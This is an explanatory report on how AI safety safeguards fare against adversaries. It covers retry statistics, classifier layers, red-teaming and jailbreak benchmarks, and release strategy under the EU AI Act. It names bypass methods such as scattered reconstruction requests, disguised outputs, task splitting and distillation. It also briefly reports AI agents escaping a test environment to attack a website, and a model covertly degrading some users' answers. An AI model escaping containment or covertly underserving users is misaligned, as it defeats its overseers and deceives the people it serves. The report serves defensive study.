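# How AI safety mitigations hold up against adversaries, and how release strategy creates systemic risk

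## What safety mitigations are, who attacks them and how models are released

A general-purpose AI model is a single trained program that can do many jobs, such as writing code, translating a contract, explaining a chemical reaction or operating a web browser. The abilities that help a toxicologist also help a poisoner, so developers add safety mitigations, or safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance that a model causes or enables severe harm. Some people deliberately try to defeat these safeguards, and when an attempt fails, they adjust their approach and try again. This is called adversarial pressure, and it makes a safeguard much harder to assess than a spelling checker, whose errors nobody is trying to find.

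A safeguard's record with ordinary users is a poor guide to how well it holds up against someone trying to break it, so safeguards have to be tested against attackers. How a model is released determines which attacks are possible. A developer can patch a filter that runs on its own servers, but anyone who downloads a model can delete the filter that came with it.

### Models, safeguards and bypasses

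An AI model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the larger system that most people use, which may also include a chat interface and content filters. Developers can add safeguards to both. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and they can use refusal training, which makes the model itself decline certain requests. The effects of both methods are stored in the weights, so any copy of the weights includes them. A safety classifier is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful, and it works only as long as somebody runs it.

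Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to train a model to refuse harmful requests, and their customers use it to adapt a model to tasks such as medical note-taking, but an attacker with the same access can try to train the refusals away. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of presenting a request so that the model does what its safeguards should block, without any change to its weights. Many jailbreaks work on only some requests. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests.

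Developers train models against known bypasses, which is called adversarial training. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires specific examples of failure, so someone has to find a weakness before the developer can fix it. One crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. These problems have led to interest in defence in depth, which stacks several independent safeguards so that an attacker who beats one still faces the others.

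### What EU law means by systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65), available on the European Commission's page *Article 3*, sets three conditions for such a risk. It must come specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer through the businesses that build on its model to their customers. A bypass that gave thousands of people competent help with a pathogen, through every product built on the same model, would plausibly meet all three conditions.

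The capability part of the test is relative. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do, so, read literally, the definition could exclude a model once newer ones surpass it, even though the model is no safer than before. In practice, classification depends largely on the computing power used in training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for developers, the Act presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can designate models below that line. For models that generate language, images or video, the marker for counting as general-purpose is 10^23 operations, a hundred times lower.

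The term "systemic risk" causes confusion because it has a different meaning in finance, where it is the danger that one institution's failure makes others fail. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, points out that the AI Act stretches the term to cover harm that arises from a model's interaction with society. Carey argues that the term then becomes a stand-in for uncertainty and leaves developers to decide much of what it means. I see no easy answer to this objection for diffuse harms such as the erosion of democratic processes.

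The EU's Code of Practice lists help with weapons or large cyberattacks as systemic risks. Both are relatively easy to define, and they are where safeguards face the most determined opponents. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" differently, for slow social effects such as changes in the labour market and a loss of human autonomy.

### Why the average misleads

A safeguard can look close to perfect over a day's traffic, because few users ask for anything dangerous and many of those who do give up after a refusal. Attackers search for inputs on which the safeguard fails and reuse the ones they find. The average failure rate on typical requests therefore doesn't measure how well the safeguard holds up against attackers.

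Even an attacker with no ingenuity gains from persistence. Chance plays a part in a model's output, so the same request can meet a refusal one time and an answer the next. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single attempt fails, (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n attempts fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one success. If p is 0.001, or 0.1% per attempt, the result would look excellent in a test summary. But the attacker's chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, about 63% after 1,000 (1 − 0.999^1000) and 95% after 3,000. Software can send thousands of attempts in parallel.

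Real attempts are not independent, and assuming that they are can either overstate or understate the attacker's success. It can overstate success because harmful requests differ in how well the safeguard covers them. If a tenth of requests have a 1% chance of working per attempt and the rest never work, the average is still 0.1%. But after 1,000 attempts on each request, the attacker has broken about 10% of them, rather than the 63% that assuming independence would predict.

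*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this by letting the chance of success vary between requests along a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large n, the share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded then shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), far more slowly than the simple formula implies. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values from one of the paper's simulations, the average attempt succeeds 9% of the time. The simple formula gives a success rate above 99.9% after 100 attempts, while the Beta model gives about 74% after 100 and about 89% after 1,000.

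In Feng and colleagues' tests, the model used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 points (1.25 in the preprint's introduction), against 12.04 for a naive baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, an attack that makes simple edits to the text did worse than a more elaborate one on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Someone testing only one attempt per request would therefore have worried about the wrong attack. This is only one model of the problem, though, and it still assumes that repeated attempts on the same request are independent.

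That assumption ignores that people can study refusals and adjust, so p can rise over successive attempts, and the simple formula then understates their chances. If the model is hosted, meaning it runs on servers controlled by the developer or its partners, the developer can learn too, and can cap n by suspending an account after a run of suspicious requests. Nobody can cap n for a person running downloaded weights on their own computer. The actual chance of success can therefore be higher or lower than 63%.

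Any such percentage also depends on what counts as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) includes a test that repeated harmful requests word for word. The success rate was 100% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 50% when a second model judged the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. Some of the remaining successes may be incoherent text that the judge missed, which the study leaves open, but a rate near half is high for an attack that only repeats the request.

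The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) says that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts succeed against leading models about half the time. If the attempts were independent, that would mean a success rate of roughly 7% per attempt. The figure needs some care because it appears alongside results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The comparable chart in Bengio and colleagues shows success rates falling, but it stops at models released in August 2025.

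### Who the attackers are

Systematic data on misuse are thin, so any typology of attackers is a sketch. Skill, budget and patience separate them reasonably well.

Curious users spend an evening trying to bypass mitigations, with no budget and no particular plan. Most do little harm themselves, but some are very good at finding bypasses, and some publish what they find.

Novices with harmful intent want an ability they lack. They have little money but may have time. Much of the work on biological safeguards is aimed at them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Novices would struggle to invent a way around safeguards or to notice when an answer they extract is wrong.

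Skilled criminal groups can automate their attempts, pay for many accounts and split a job into pieces that each look harmless. They will keep going as long as the expected profit covers the cost. States have specialist staff and large budgets, and can work for years. They may also need jailbreaks less, since they can build their own models or try to steal someone else's weights. Security analyses by AI companies show that malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations.

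*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes a non-state threat as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. That passage covers break-ins at the developer, such as the theft of model weights. It gives no comparable figure for people who attack a model through its inputs.

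The types of attacker are not fully separate, because novices can copy bypasses that experts publish. An expert may spend weeks finding a bypass that a novice might then copy in minutes, so a safeguard can fail against novices even if none of them could have found the bypass themselves.

### Five forms of release

What any of these people can try depends on what the developer has handed over. From the most closed form to the most open:

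- **Internal use:** only the developer's own staff and systems run the model, although the European Commission can treat even this as placing it on the market if a service to outsiders depends on it.
- **Vetted users:** the developer gives access to selected people or organisations after checking who they are.
- **Public API:** anyone with an account can send requests to a hosted model through a programming interface (API), or through an app built on one.
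- **API with fine-tuning:** customers can also train their own version of the model on their own data, while the weights stay on the host's servers.
- **Downloadable weights:** anyone can copy the model, run it on their own machines and change it, which makes it an open-weight model.

Bengio and colleagues use a finer, seven-step scale. It separates access through an app from access through an API, and divides open releases by their licence and by whether the developer also publishes training data and code. These distinctions matter a good deal to researchers and businesses but less to an attacker, who needs only the weights and will probably ignore a licence clause against misuse.

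An attacker with ordinary API access can vary only the inputs. Fine-tuning access also lets an attacker change the model's underlying behaviour, and an attacker who has the weights can do both in private. Samwald and colleagues therefore count "release and distribution strategies" among the possible sources of systemic risk. A release strategy determines who gets the model, in what form, through which channels and in what order. The order matters because a developer can start with vetted users and widen access later, or close an API it has opened, but cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

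## How safeguards on a hosted model work and where they fail

As long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, every request and every answer passes through machines the developer controls. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists five kinds of safeguard in current use: filtering the training data, further training of the model, monitoring, access control, and testing before release. A hosted release adds monitoring and access control, which only work if someone hosts the model.

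Someone who asks a hosted model to find an exploitable flaw in widely used network software may work for the company that maintains the software, or may be planning to break into its customers' systems.

### One request, layer by layer

The developer starts with what it knows about the account, such as an email address, a payment card, a location and a record of earlier use. It can turn away people it has already banned, limit the number of requests, and reserve risky abilities for customers whose identity it has checked. But account data reveal little about intentions, and people can open new accounts or use borrowed or stolen ones. Even simple facts are hard to establish. In June 2026 a US government order required Anthropic to keep two of its Claude models from foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because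 it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

An input classifier, usually smaller than the main model, next scores the request for signs of harm. It can stop a plainly dangerous request before the main model writes anything. Because it scores only the text, it fails when a harmful request looks harmless as written. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes "reconstruction attacks", which scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a longer harmless text and rely on the main model to reassemble them.

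If a request gets past the input classifier, the main model may still decline it, because it was trained to refuse harmful requests. The main model has far more knowledge than a small filter, so it can recognise dangers that take expertise to spot. But its training also rewards helpfulness, which jailbreaks exploit. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a Claude model on jailbreak attempts held out of the classifiers' training data. The model refused 14% of them on its own, and the system refused over 95% when classifiers were added. Those attempts were designed to defeat refusals, so the 14% doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmful requests made openly.

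An output classifier rescores the answer after each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, and cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. This catches dangerous answers to innocent-looking requests. It fails when an attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could interpret it without the request. It can also fail because of software bugs. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, one apparent universal jailbreak worked only because a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

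Disguising an answer tends to make it worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of this kind to Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. A novice who can't tell which answers are wrong would get little use from a model this inaccurate. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

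### What the developer can do afterwards

Some misuse shows up only across many requests, so developers also search their logs for patterns. By the time they find misuse this way, the user already has the answers. Many businesses also don't want a developer to keep their conversations, which this kind of review normally requires. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, describes a compromise that Anthropic opened to eligible business customers on 23 November 2026. Automated monitoring looks for misuse across requests, while the conversations stay in storage that the customer controls. Anthropic receives information about the flagged cases but can't read the conversations, so the customer's own security team reviews them and reports back. This should help a company whose employee or software agent misuses the model, but it would help much less if the customer were the attacker.

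The developer can also punish users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, warn that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access. The company uses automated and human review and considers severity and repeat behaviour, according to SC Media. When a user requests child sexual abuse material, ChatGPT ends the conversation and shows a warning, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions or, after a separate review, permanent closure. The measures for these requests cover personal accounts on the web and in mobile apps, but not yet business or education workspaces, voice mode, the desktop apps or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

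Finally, the developer can patch the weakness. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, one of the two suspended models, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Other techniques may succeed more often. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

OpenAI includes more than user-facing filters in its account of its layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, names four kinds of measure:

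- **Model alignment:** training a model to behave as intended.
- **Sandboxing:** running a model in an isolated environment.
- **Blocking safeguards:** stopping harmful requests or answers.
- **Monitoring:** watching how people use a model and what it does.

OpenAI applies safeguards in three stages: while it develops a model, when its own staff start to use it, and when it opens the model to customers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a safety review of the model and its protections comes before each move from one stage to the next.

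Many of these safeguards protect against the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain its most capable systems. Sandboxing also doesn't stop a model from giving a customer a working exploit, so OpenAI has to rely on model training, blocking and monitoring to protect against hostile users.

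EconoTimes also describes an emergency control that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. OpenAI's most capable research models also stop producing output if the control system goes down. It makes sense for a public service to block requests when its classifier crashes, too, because letting them through unchecked would give attackers a good reason to crash it.

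### Where to set the threshold

A classifier scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold the developer sets. Harmful requests are so rare that even a very accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier blocks 95 of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It then blocks about 50,000 harmless requests a day, and only about one blocked request in 530 is harmful.

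Staff couldn't check all of these by hand, because at two minutes per request, the day's flags would fill more than 200 eight-hour shifts. The developer also couldn't reasonably ban people after a single flag, since a harmless user who sends 20 requests a day would have nearly a 10% chance of being flagged on any given day (1 − 0.995^20).

Raising the threshold until the classifier flags only 0.05% of harmless requests would cut false alarms to about 5,000 a day, but more of the 100 harmful requests would get through. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developer needs a better classifier.

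The errors also affect some users more than others. A security engineer may trigger the filter all day, while someone who asks for recipes may never trigger it. Tech Jacks Solutions makes this point about Anthropic's early, self-reported figure that Fable 5's safeguards send requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average is of little use to someone whose work regularly triggers the filter.

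Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a good example of these choices. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a small group of trusted partners received. Anthropic trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories of request:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware | Block everything |
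| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents | Allow; any block is probably an error |

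The request to find a flaw in network software could fall into either dual-use category, depending on whether other models could find the same flaw. The wording of the request doesn't show which category applies, and the category can change when a competitor releases a better model.

Fable 5 blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests because of what Anthropic calls a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the developer blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. A request has to look very clearly safe to be allowed. "Classifier margin" is a clearer name, since the EU's Code of Practice uses "safety margin" for the allowance for error when judging whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic made the classifier margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing this would frustrate users.

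The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may get a request just past the classifier without reaching anything dangerous, because the requests nearest the boundary are mostly harmless. But the margin also makes the product very restrictive. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the filters as "almost certainly stricter" than those of any other frontier model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the company has since updated the biology classifier so that it triggers on many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

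Instead of refusing certain Fable 5 requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities, the system passes them to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This makes it more acceptable for the safeguards to catch harmless requests too, since a student with a harmless biology question still gets an answer. The approach works only if the older model can't do the dangerous task.

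Users also need to know when the switch happens. At launch, Fable 5 degraded its answers to people who asked for help training frontier language models, without telling them. Understanding AI reports that, after a backlash, Anthropic announced it would openly switch those users to Opus 4.8 instead. Secrecy gives attackers less to learn from, because they can't tell when the classifier has fired, but honest users can't tell either when an answer is worse than it should be.

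### Dual use and split tasks

Better classifiers can reduce some of these errors, but dual use limits how much they can help. A penetration tester and a burglar can send the same request. They differ in who they are and whether the system's owner has agreed, but the text can't reliably establish either, since anyone can claim to have permission. If 1% of the people who send a particular request are malicious, and the classifier has only the request to go on, blocking it turns away 99 honest people for every attacker.

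Anthropic therefore considers how much a capability helps attackers compared with defenders. Defenders regularly practise evading detection and moving data out of a network, but both are on the prohibited list because these techniques can do great harm and are common in real attacks. Finding flaws is different, since defenders must know about a flaw before they can fix it.

An attacker can make judgment even harder by splitting a harmful project into steps that each look harmless. A filter that checks one request at a time then has no basis for blocking any of them. Abdullahi cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations, described in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, in which attackers divided the work among several AI agents.

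A hypothetical calculation shows why it helps to consider a project's requests together. Suppose one project in 100,000 is malicious, and a certain kind of request is three times as likely in a malicious project as in a harmless one. After one such request, the odds of malice are still only about 3 in 100,000, too low to justify blocking it under any sensible threshold. After ten such requests, if each counts as independent evidence, the original odds are multiplied by 3^10, or about 59,000, and the probability of malice reaches 37%.

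In practice the evidence would be weaker, because an authorised security test can involve the same ten steps. The reviewer also has to know that the ten requests belong together, and an attacker can make this harder by spreading them over several accounts or several companies' models.

Adversarial distillation is an extreme form of the same problem. An attacker collects a model's answers, many of them harmless, and uses them to train a second model that gains some of the original's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a defence that combines training, classifiers, API protections and investigations of coordinated activity. It focuses on the model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps users don't normally see, because these are especially valuable as training data.

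In OpenAI's own automated test, attacks aimed at recovering that reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. Because both the model and the safeguards changed, the test doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop. It also doesn't measure how much an attacker could learn from ordinary visible answers.

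### Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed public evidence on classifiers comes from two Anthropic papers. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what is permitted, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what is forbidden, such as scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. They used a language model without the usual training against harmful answers to write requests and responses of both kinds. They then translated and paraphrased this material, recast it in the style of known jailbreaks, and added new machine-generated attacks and a pool of harmless text. Finally, they fine-tuned language models on the resulting data to act as classifiers. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new training data.

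The system has an input classifier and an output classifier. At each token, the output classifier estimates from the text so far the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team a prototype, which means trying to break it on the developer's behalf. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of work (the central estimate is 4,720), nobody got all ten answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody got more than six answers with detail similar to an unprotected model's.

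That prototype refused far too many harmless requests for a commercial product. The team then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers and rules about chemical weapons. It raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 95% refusal rate on jailbreak attempts comes from automated tests of this later version. The human red-teaming results and the low refusal rate on ordinary traffic come from different systems, so the paper doesn't show that one system achieved both.

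Cunningham and colleagues made three main changes. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges each answer together with its request. This makes scattered requests and disguised answers easier to catch, but it used 50% more computation than the older system. To save money, they then added a first classifier that needs little computation. It checks all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at this first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't block anyone, so the developer can make the first classifier very sensitive.

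Finally, they used a linear probe as the cheap classifier. A probe reads the main model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes anyway while processing text, and turns them into a probability of harm:

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W contains one learned weight for each activation, b is a learned constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. This takes very little computation. In the paper's example, which uses two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

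Training the probe was difficult because the label "harmful" applies to a whole exchange, including its harmless opening. The team averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and, during training, gave the most weight to the places where its scores for harm were highest. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best version let about 1.4% of attacks through.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the decision depends on a sum of the two raw scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The table compares four stages of the work. A "high-risk" find is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

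| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk finds and attempts | Finds per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

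The savings in computation are the clearest result. The low refusal rate is also convincing because it comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, while the classifiers ran in the background. On the illustrative service with 10 million daily requests, a 0.05% rate would mean about 5,000 refusals a day, compared with roughly 38,000 at the 0.38% rate reported in 2025.

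The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming against the final system, nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail. But the comparison of discovery rates depends on a single high-risk find. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 such finds on average. If attempts are independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of one or none. Chance is a less likely explanation for the five finds against the cascade, because the old rate would predict more than ten. Even in that comparison, though, the rewards, the test questions and the model behind the classifiers had all changed.

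The red-teaming programme also missed a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade. No participant found one, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote concerns the cascade, not the final system, but it is still a good reason to treat a failure to find a jailbreak as evidence only of what those testers could find in the time they had.

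### How much extra layers and bans add

The case for stacking safeguards depends on how their failures overlap. Suppose that three layers each stop 90% of attacks and that their failures are independent. The share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose instead that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness common to all three layers and always succeed, while the layers stop the remaining 95% as before. The share that gets through is

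0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1%, some fifty times as much.

Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal the shared weakness. Each would stop 85.5% of all attacks (0.95 × 0.9), and a developer who multiplied the three miss rates of 14.5% would expect only 0.3% to get through. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help, since at least 5% would still get through. A layer that stopped half of the attacks using the shared weakness would roughly halve the number of attacks that succeed.

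Safeguards sometimes share weaknesses. The attacks that Cunningham and colleagues found against the older classifiers could defeat the input and output filters together by combining a scattered request with a disguised answer. The linear probe helps with this problem and takes little compute. Its scores on jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all of them learned from similar data. Combining the probe with one small classifier stopped more attacks and took less compute than combining two separate classifiers.

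Bans instead make each attempt more expensive. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the developer bans an account after 20 attempts. By the retry formula, an account then has about a 2% chance of succeeding before the ban (1 − 0.999^20), so an attacker needs about 50 accounts on average for one success. The average number of attempts is still 1,000. Half of all attackers would succeed within 35 accounts, while one in twenty would still not have succeeded after about 150.

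Whether 50 accounts are a serious obstacle depends on what an account costs. At $2 each, the attacker pays $100, which a criminal group could easily afford. If each account requires a stolen or borrowed identity at $200, the total is $10,000, and most curious users and many novices would give up. The figure of 50 assumes that the developer notices every failed attempt. If it notices only half, each account lasts for about 40 attempts and the attacker needs about 25 accounts. A developer that can link accounts through payment details or similar requests can close many of them at once, which raises the number the attacker needs.

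An attacker would need many more accounts to get past a stronger classifier. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At 20 attempts per account, that would take about 9,900 accounts, although attackers who had to pay for accounts would probably choose their attempts more carefully.

Bans are much less effective once somebody finds a universal jailbreak. The chance of success per attempt then rises above 0.1%, and anyone who learns the technique may need only one new account to use it until the developer patches the weakness.

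## Testing how well safeguards resist attack

Failed attacks, however many, don't prove that a safeguard has no bypass, though a single successful attack proves that it has one. Interpreting a test result therefore requires knowing who attacked the safeguard, how, and for how long.

### What testers measure

The easiest test to run uses a fixed list of attacks against a model and measures the share that succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body then called the AI Safety Institute, did this with four widely used chatbots in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (2024) reports that all four gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when the researchers ran the same attacks five times in a row. Because the list doesn't change, a developer can rerun the test after every update. But a developer can also train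 a model against a public list, and a low attack success rate may then reflect little more than that training.

Another approach is to count the hours a skilled attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak. This is closer to what a safeguard is for, since real attackers also have limited time. But the result depends heavily on who the attacker is and what they already know, and it doesn't cover later attackers, who may copy the technique.

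Bounties pay outsiders to report bypasses, which brings in people the developer would not have thought to hire. But bounties reveal only the bypasses that people choose to report. Someone who could earn more by selling a bypass, or who wants to use it, has little reason to report it. Honest testers also miss some bypasses. For example, outside experts found a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's own red-teaming of its two-stage classifiers had missed.

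In a covert test, the testers use the service like any other customer and don't tell the developer, who therefore can't prepare for it. The test covers account checks, monitoring and bans as well as the model. Covert tests are slow, so they tend to be small.

### Attacks that adjust to the defence

A static test uses a list of attacks that is written in advance and doesn't change in response to the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and changes each attempt based on how the last one failed.

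In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack suited to each defence. Some attacks were automated, scoring each attempt and improving on it, and others came from a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

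The original figures were therefore near zero mostly because the attacks were weak. The experiment doesn't show how much computing power such attacks need, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a large amount. They also tested each defence in isolation, so the 90% figure isn't an estimate for a hosted service with several layers of defence and a team that bans accounts.

Static tests are still worth running because a model that fails against old, public attacks will fail against new ones too. Passing these tests, however, doesn't show that a model can resist new attacks.

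### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the best-known figures for expert effort. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The work required had increased, though. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique against the first, but the second took more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

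The 40-fold figure comes from only two systems, and luck plays a part in any search. If search times follow an exponential distribution, the expert is equally likely to succeed in any given minute of searching. Under that assumption, if both systems were equally hard to break, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time (1/43). The second system was therefore probably harder. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the average times runs from about 1 to about 1,600, so the estimate is very loose. The model is also crude, because the first expert was applying a known technique rather than searching from scratch.

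AISI's Xander Davies is similarly cautious. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". He also gives figures that show how much the choice of test matters:

- **Harm category:** one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.
- **Developer:** some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break, while others took about five hours.

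A developer could truthfully report the five-hour figure for one category of harm even if someone could bypass the same model's safeguards in another category in 10 minutes. AISI attributes the gap between categories partly to classifiers that cover only one kind of harm. It also suggests that categories with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because the developer can block more requests without refusing many legitimate ones. Coverage can also be patchy within a category, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

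AISI found little relationship between models' capability, measured by their scores on the GPQA science questions, and how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.3), so differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies describes a slight positive trend, far smaller than the effect of deliberate investment in defences. A developer therefore can't count on its next model being harder to break just because it is more capable.

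AISI has also kept improving its own attacks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the test gives some idea of what an attacker might gain from a complete bypass, but not of how hard the bypass would be.

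### FAR.AI's leaderboard

AISI doesn't name the models in these comparisons, but FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, names the models it tests. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks against four developers' flagship models in June and July 2026.

The team began with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Each attack combines several techniques, so more than 100 million attacks are possible. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

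The 360 harmful requests, or "attacker goals", covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half stated a harmful aim more openly. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team used three rounds:

1. Each combination faced eight requests per area, and the team kept it for any area where it worked on at least half.
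2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that area and again had to work on at least half.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 requests in the area. Those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

The results split the models into two groups. The table counts combinations that were universal in at least one area.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
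|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

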